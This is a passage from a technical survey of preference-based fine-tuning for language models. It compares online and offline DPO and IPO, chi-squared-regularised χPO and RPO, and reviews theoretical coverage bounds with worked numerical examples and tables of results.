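| Hybrid DPO | yes | yes | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The hybrid method did best. GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of offline DPO on 42 of 100 prompts and preferred those of offline DPO on 13. But multi-step RSO achieved 85% of the hybrid method's improvement in gold reward on the HH-RLHF prompts and 93% on the UltraFeedback prompts, with responses no longer than those of offline DPO. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore did not require new preference information.

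This result fits the account of DPO's weakness better than it fits the online theorems. In the theorems, new labels help by correcting the reward estimate where it was uncertain. Multi-step RSO keeps the same reward estimate and changes only the responses DPO trains on, so the loss constrains the policy on responses closer to those it will generate. Xiong and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a reward function is simpler than a policy and generalises better from the same comparisons. They still prefer new labels when developers can get them, because a learned reward becomes unreliable far from its training data.

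They also ran a larger experiment with Zephyr-SFT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. After three rounds of online DPO, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and beat a model that its developers had trained with offline DPO on UltraFeedback. The two training sets differed in the source of the responses and the labeller, as well as in when the data was collected.

Ye and colleagues compared the offline IPO model described earlier, which learned from newly generated pairs, with an online version. They started from the same Zephyr model and used a preference model based on Llama 3-8B to label the pairs in every condition.

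| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate against offline IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 4.63% | 12% |
| Offline DPO | 9.33% | 41% |
| Offline IPO | 9.36% | 50% |
| Online IPO, three rounds | 17.67% | 78% |

The online method nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but how much of the gain is due to coverage depends partly on which model generated the offline pairs. The description of the experiment does not name that model, though the initial model is the obvious candidate. If the initial model did generate them, the offline data had no mismatch of the kind measured between the two Gemma models, and coverage could be poor only because the target was far from the initial model.

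The online method also differed in other ways. One response in each pair was the best of four samples, chosen in a small tournament, so the pairs contained better responses and clearer differences. The method also retrained its own preference model after each round, then trained the policy on further samples labelled by that model. The gain of 8.3 percentage points combines the effects of all these changes. A comparison with offline IPO on best-of-four pairs from the initial model would have separated the effect of selection from that of fresh data.

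### Experiments that hold coverage fixed

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the coverage explanation more directly in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. They found that online training beat offline training at the same KL divergence from the initial model. They then trained an offline policy on shuffled pairs from an online run. It saw the same responses and labels as the online policy but still did worse. Response quality did not fully explain the gap either, and the gap remained with larger policies and with losses that do not contrast two responses. They concluded that training on samples from the current policy is important in itself.

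Song and colleagues suggest their separation might explain this gap, and the shuffled data does not rule that out. That data contains responses from every stage of a successful run, so it covers a good target well, but this partial coverage is not enough to match online training. The offline policy does not follow the same path as the online run, and nothing in its loss prevents it from moving probability to texts that appear in neither run's data, as in the example with y3. If an online policy did the same, those texts would be sampled in the next batch and labeled. The relevant difference may be coverage of the learned policy's own responses, which no dataset can guarantee in advance. Training HyPO on the shuffled pairs would help to test this, because HyPO adds control over those responses without adding labels.

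Tang and colleagues also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses people would prefer but worse at writing good responses, while online training did the opposite. This finding does not follow from any of the coverage theorems. In the theory of DPO, an accurate implicit reward and a good policy are the same thing wherever the data covers the responses.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the training responses. Fully online DPO and versions with periodic updates performed about equally well on mathematics and instruction following, and all clearly beat offline DPO. Coverage would predict this result if the policy moves only a little between updates, because slightly old responses would still cover it. The result is harder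 to reconcile with the view that every sample must come from the current policy.

Replacing a dataset's responses with the model's own does not always help. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, the 2025 study mentioned earlier, found the model's own responses about three times as effective as a static dataset for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs diverse data to learn the preferences and later benefits more from high-quality data. Coverage suggests a similar explanation. If a model rarely writes good responses, its own samples cover the target poorly, and a dataset from stronger models may cover it better. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, described earlier, used its six data settings to tune each training method, and they do not isolate the effect of the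 data's source.

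## Stronger penalties and sharper bounds, 2024 to 2026

HyPO and multi-step RSO had already shown that changing the method can improve a policy without new labels. Other theorists kept the dataset fixed and studied how much a stronger penalty, a different loss or a closer analysis could achieve. Their guarantees need only partial coverage, but the shift coefficient still appears in nearly all of them.

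### Why a KL penalty misses rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation is partly the fault of the KL penalty, which is weakest where the reward estimate is least reliable. They penalise the chi-squared divergence instead:

χ²(π ‖ π0) = ½ E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²] = ½ (E_π[π/π0] − 1).

E_π[π/π0] is the average density ratio, so when π0 wrote the data, this penalty charges a policy for its own shift coefficient.

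Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and π0 produces A 99.99% of the time and B 0.01%. A new policy produces B 10% of the time, so its density ratio on B is 1,000. Its KL divergence from π0 is only 0.60 nats, while its chi-squared divergence is 49.9. The KL divergence is small because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is 6.9 for B, and weights it by the new policy's 10% probability of producing B.

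The second number is a better guide to the risk. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on responses from π0. If all the error falls on B, the reward of B is wrong by 100ε, and the policy's expected reward is wrong by 10ε. The square root of the average density ratio is also 10. If π0 instead writes B once in a million responses, and the new policy still writes it 10% of the time, the worst error in expected reward grows tenfold, to 100ε, but the KL divergence rises only to 1.06 nats.

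### A DPO loss with the density ratio in it

DPO works because the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Other penalties allow the same step. If the penalty is η E_π0[f(π/π0)] for a convex function f, the optimal policy satisfies

r(x, y) = η f′(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt,

provided that it gives every response a positive probability. For the KL penalty, f′(z) is log z + 1, which falls to minus infinity at zero and so keeps every probability positive. For the chi-squared penalty, f′(z) is z − 1. This is finite at zero, so the optimal policy may drop some responses entirely, and the formula fails for them.

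Huang and colleagues therefore add the two penalties together, which gives f′(z) = φ(z) = z + log z. Write ρ_w and ρ_l for the ratios π/π0 of the preferred and the rejected response. Their method, χPO, minimises the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(clip[η φ(ρ_w) − η φ(ρ_l)]),

where the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R for rewards between 0 and R. DPO has log ρ in place of φ(ρ) and no clip.

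The extra term greatly lowers the limit on the best policy's density ratios. Some response always has a ratio of at most 1, so its φ is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so every other response has a φ of at most 1 + R/η, and its ratio can't exceed that limit. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty.

In the two-response example with η = 0.1, suppose the fitted reward of B is 1 higher than that of A. The KL solution then produces B 69% of the time, and the χPO solution 0.09%. If B is actually worse by 1, the KL solution loses 0.69 in expected reward and the χPO solution loses almost nothing. But if the estimate is right, the χPO solution misses nearly all of the available gain.

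The limit applies to the whole response, so a ratio of 11, or 2.4 nats, averages about 0.01 nats per token over 250 tokens. A policy 25 nats from π0, like those on Bai and colleagues' training curves, could be an exact χPO solution only if η were around 10⁻¹¹. The method keeps the policy close enough to π0 for the data to remain informative, rather than making distant policies safe to reach.

### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

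Huang and colleagues assume that π0 wrote both responses in each pair, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy family contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. Let C be the target's average density ratio and ε the root-mean-square error of the learned reward differences on the data. With high probability, for every target π* at once,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × (√C × ε + ηC + ε²/η).

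Here J is the expected reward without any penalty. ε shrinks like 1/√n, with the usual factor that grows exponentially in R.

The term √C × ε bounds the error in the target's estimated reward, and ηC comes from the penalty on the target. The last term, ε²/η, replaces the learned policy's own coefficient, Ĉ, because a bound containing Ĉ would require full coverage. The learned policy's overvaluation is at most about √Ĉ × ε, but the objective subtracts about ηĈ/2, and the difference √Ĉ × ε − ηĈ/2 never exceeds ε²/(2η), however large Ĉ is. A KL penalty does not cancel the overvaluation this way, since Ĉ can be huge even when the KL divergence is under one nat.

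Setting η to ε/√C makes all three terms equal and gives the familiar √(C/n), but the developer would need to know C. Without knowing C, the developer can set η proportional to ε, which gives C/√n for all targets. Huang and colleagues prove that some η achieves √(C/n) for every target simultaneously, but they say it is unclear how to find that η from data.

The χPO paper also acknowledges that its proof can't use the smaller class coefficients of earlier theorems. For 250-token responses in the toy language with a single-feature reward, the class coefficient was 24, but the χPO bound would use the average density ratio, which was 2 × 10^19.

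A four-response problem from the paper shows the intended benefit. The numbers here are for n = 1,000 comparisons:

| Response | Probability under π0 | True reward | Other candidate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y1 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| y3 | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14% chance that no comparison includes y1 or y2. The two candidates then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, with η = 0.032, the DPO policy outputs y2 more than 99.9% of the time and loses 0.50 relative to always outputting y0. The χPO policy outputs y0 99.2% of the time and loses 0.004.

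A larger η reduces DPO's loss on this prompt, to only 0.03 at η = 0.145. Huang and colleagues' full proof therefore adds another prompt, where y0 is only slightly better than the alternatives and a large η prevents the policy from learning the difference. Across both prompts, DPO's loss shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any choice of η. Increasing n from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32.

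The experiments used a Pythia model with about a billion parameters and the Reddit summarisation task. GPT-4o compared each summary with a baseline, and the table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| η | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
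| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerates long training and a small η far better than DPO does. The best results of the two methods are indistinguishable, though, and the same η means a stronger penalty for χPO, because its objective contains the whole KL penalty plus the chi-squared term. The evidence is for robustness to poor settings, on one small model, and not for a better policy when both methods are well tuned.

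### A supervised loss as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, kept the KL penalty and made the reward pessimistic. Their theoretical method gives each policy the score

min over r in G of { α (E_π[r] − E_ρ[r] − η KL(π ‖ π0)) + L(r) },

and returns the policy with the highest score. L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under r, ρ is a baseline policy, and α is a weight. A candidate reward can lower the score by undervaluing π, but L(r) rises if it then fits the data badly. This replaces the confidence set in Zhan, Uehara and colleagues' algorithm with a single objective.

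With α and η both of order 1/√n, the loss relative to any target π* is at most a constant times

(C √(log(N/δ)) + KL(π* ‖ π0))/√n,

where N measures the size of the reward family and the constant grows like e^(2R). C is the class coefficient of Zhan and colleagues. It appears without a square root because α is fixed in advance. The proof leads to terms of order αC and 1/(αn), so an α tuned to C would restore √(C/n).

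The bound depends on the target's distance from π0 only through the KL divergence, not its exponential. A target 25 nats away adds 25/√n to the bound, or 0.08 with 100,000 comparisons. In the toy language, where C is 24, the published constants give a requirement of about 48 million comparisons for a loss of 0.1 with R = 1 and log(N/δ) = 10. This number is large, but it does not depend on the density ratio.

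Finding the worst reward for every policy is impractical for a language model. Liu and colleagues swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the method chooses the reward first and the best policy for it second. That policy has the usual closed form. Substituting it leaves

DPO loss + αη × E_ρ[−log π(y|x)].

If ρ is the distribution of the preferred responses in the dataset, the new term is the ordinary supervised loss on those responses. The resulting method is called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). DPO's loss alone allows probability to move to unseen bad responses, as in the example with y3, and the supervised term pulls that probability back to the preferred ones.

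The swap is valid only if, for any two rewards in the family and any weights, the family contains a third reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs for every policy. Families closed under averaging, such as linear rewards, satisfy this condition. Networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two networks' rewards may not be expressible by a network of the same size.

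Huang and colleagues use the same four-response problem to show that RPO can fail without the condition. When y1 and y2 are missing from the data, the two candidate rewards have the same likelihood. They also have the same supervised loss, because they differ only by exchanging y1 and y2, which are equally common in the baseline. RPO must choose one of the two corresponding policies, so it can put nearly all its probability on y2, as DPO does, whatever the weight on the supervised loss.

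Averaging the two candidate rewards would solve the problem. The average is 0.5 for each of y0, y1 and y2, and its KL solution outputs y0 99.8% of the time. The original version of Liu and colleagues' method also succeeds, because it can return any policy and y0 is a safe choice under both rewards. The objection therefore applies to the practical algorithm, not to the theorem for the maximin score.

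The December 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' paper states the condition as an assumption and notes that convex families satisfy it. Whether language models satisfy it remains open. Averaging two rewards means taking a normalised geometric mean of the two policies, which a single network may not be able to represent. Enlarging the family to include all averages would make the swap valid, but C could then grow because it is a maximum over the family. How far a large network is from meeting the condition is an empirical question, and a family of only two rewards is an extreme case.

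For two 7-billion-parameter models, RPO beat DPO in 56% and 54% of GPT-4's comparisons on 150 prompts each, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% with DPO to 23.3% with RPO for one model, and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO also kept the probability of preferred responses higher than DPO did, as its loss directly requires.

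### Faster rates with the same coefficient

The bounds so far compare expected rewards. If the objective includes the KL penalty, the error can fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The loss of a learned policy is then η KL(π̂ ‖ π*), by the identity behind the exact solution. For nearby policies, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference between them, so a small error in the reward causes a much smaller loss.

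For any penalty of the form η E_μ[f(π/μ)], with data from μ = π0 and a small reward error e, the loss is at most about

E_μ[e² / f″(π*/μ)] / (2η).

For the KL penalty, f″(z) = 1/z, and the numerator becomes E_π*[e²]. The coverage coefficient C remains because the bound must still convert error on the data into error under π*. Because the loss now depends on the squared error, C appears to the first power rather than under a square root.

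Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved such a bound under partial coverage. Earlier analyses had either required full coverage or obtained only the slower rate. The algorithm penalises each response separately, like Option II of Xiong and colleagues. To reach a loss of ε it needs, up to logarithms, about

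n = C log N / (ηε)

samples, where C is a class coefficient averaged over the target's responses. The main theorem assumes recorded rewards, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to comparisons. Their lower bound has the same form with the largest density ratio as C, so no algorithm can avoid multiplying by a coefficient in the worst case.

The older rate needs about C/ε² samples, leaving out log N. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the new rate reduces this from 10,000 × C to 1,000 × C. The reduction is a factor of η/ε, which does not depend on C. If C is e^25, both rates require an impractical number of samples, about 7 × 10^14 for the older rate and 7 × 10^13 for the new one.

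Zhao and colleagues' upper and lower bounds used different coefficients. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, closed the gap for S prompts and A unrelated responses. The loss is of order

- SAC/(ηn) when η is at least about √(SAC/n), and
- √(SAC/n) when η is smaller,

where C is the largest density ratio. Lower bounds match both lines up to logarithms. For example, if SAC is 10,000 and n is 100 million, the change occurs at η = 0.01. With η = 0.1 the loss is about 0.001, while a negligible η gives 0.01. The fast rate begins only once n exceeds SAC/η², so a large coefficient also postpones it. For text, A is the number of possible responses, so the result settles the simplest case and is not a usable bound for language models.

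Chi-squared regularisation seems to remove the coefficient. Its f″ is 1, so the formula gives E_μ[e²]/(2η), which measures error only on the data. Zhao and colleagues prove this for every f whose second derivative stays above some positive number. About log N/(ηε) samples are then enough, without pessimism or any coverage assumption.

But the loss is now measured against the best policy under a penalised objective, and the penalty on a target policy is η(C − 1)/2. Comparing expected rewards requires adding this penalty back, which gives a total of order ηC + log N/(ηn). The coefficient C now enters through the penalty instead of the learning error, and the best η again gives √(C log N/n).

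*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate under partial coverage for forward KL, KL(π0 ‖ π), which reverses the arguments of KL(π ‖ π0). For forward KL, f″(z) is 1/z², so the approximate formula weights errors by the square of the density ratio. This suggests that forward KL protects less against rare responses than reverse KL does.

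| Result | What the loss measures | How the bound depends on C |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Expected reward | √(C/n) if η is tuned to the target, C/√n otherwise |
| Liu and colleagues | Expected reward | C/√n, with a class coefficient |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL | Reward minus penalty | C/(ηn), with a class coefficient |
| Zhao and colleagues, chi-squared | Reward minus penalty | No C, but the penalty on the target contains it |
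| Ji and colleagues | Reward minus penalty | C/(ηn) or √(C/n), depending on η |

### Better coverage from an imperfect reward model

The identity between loss and KL divergence also suggests a use for reward models from earlier projects. Suppose one of these models, r′, never differs from the true reward by more than a, and let π′ be the exact KL solution for r′. Then π*/π′ is at most exp(2a/η) for every response, with one factor of exp(a/η) from the reward and one from the normalising sum. With a = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the ratio is at most 7.4 for responses of any length, whereas the ratio for data from π0 could be as high as 22,000. A developer commissioning a new dataset could therefore sample the responses from π′.

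The average ratio may be lower still if π′ is already a good policy. If T is the largest value of π*/π′, then

E_π*[π*/π′] ≤ 1 + K × (J(π*) − J(π′))/η, where K = (T − 1)²/(T − 1 − ln T).

With t = π*/π′, the left side minus 1 is the average of (t − 1)² under π′. The loss divided by η is the average of t − 1 − ln t under π′. When T = 7.4, K is 9.3. If π′ loses 0.02 relative to the optimum, the average density ratio is at most 2.9.

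A uniform limit on the error of r′ is a strong assumption. If r′ greatly overvalues a few bad responses, π′ may put most of its probability on them and little on good ones. Mixing in responses from π0 limits the damage, as it does with data from other models, but none of this improves an existing dataset.

### Competing with the best policy the data covers

If the optimal policy's coefficient is e^25, the theorems for expected reward still apply to less ambitious targets. Suppose the true rewards of π0's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A target that writes only the best fraction p of them, in their original proportions, has C = 1/p and an expected reward of 1 − p/2. Let the bound on the loss be 10√(C/n) when the developer tunes η to the target and 10C/√n otherwise, with a million comparisons. Subtracting the loss gives the reward that each target guarantees:

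| C | Target's reward | Guaranteed reward, η tuned | Guaranteed reward, η not tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.835 |
| 7 | 0.929 | 0.902 | 0.859 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.930 | 0.775 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.895 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.683 | None |
| e^25 | 1.000 | None | None |

The best guarantee comes from a target with a coefficient of about 20. Raising the coefficient from there to 100 adds 0.02 to the target's reward but 0.055 to the error. The target at e^25 is almost perfect, but its bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The learned policy doesn't have to match any particular row, and a guarantee that holds for all targets at once gives it the best value in the column.

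Best-of-40 sampling from π0 with the true reward has nearly the same coefficient, 20.3, and an expected reward of 0.976. In this example, the guarantee from a fixed dataset is therefore close to what a developer could get by drawing 40 responses and having a perfect judge pick the best. This is substantially better than 0.5 and doesn't depend on response length.

The guarantee depends on how common good responses are. In the earlier task, where every step must be correct, a policy that writes only correct answers has C = 194 with 50 steps, and the tuned bound guarantees a reward of 0.86. With 200 steps, that policy's C is 1.4 × 10^9. A policy with a coefficient of 1,000 can then succeed at most 0.08% of the time, and its error bound is 0.32, so the data covers no policy worth matching.

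Competing with a covered policy also requires a reward that ranks policies. For general preferences, which allow cycles, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the equilibrium policy has a density ratio of at most 2. Every algorithm still has a loss of at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it receives, where the loss is the sum of what each side could gain by changing its policy. Some coverage of opponents, which Ye and colleagues' theorem requires, is therefore unavoidable. An iterated version of χPO relaxes the requirement, so that the data must cover only a nearly best reply to each policy. If the strongest reply to the learned policy is a kind of response that π0 almost never generates, the comparisons can't reveal the learned policy's weakness against it.
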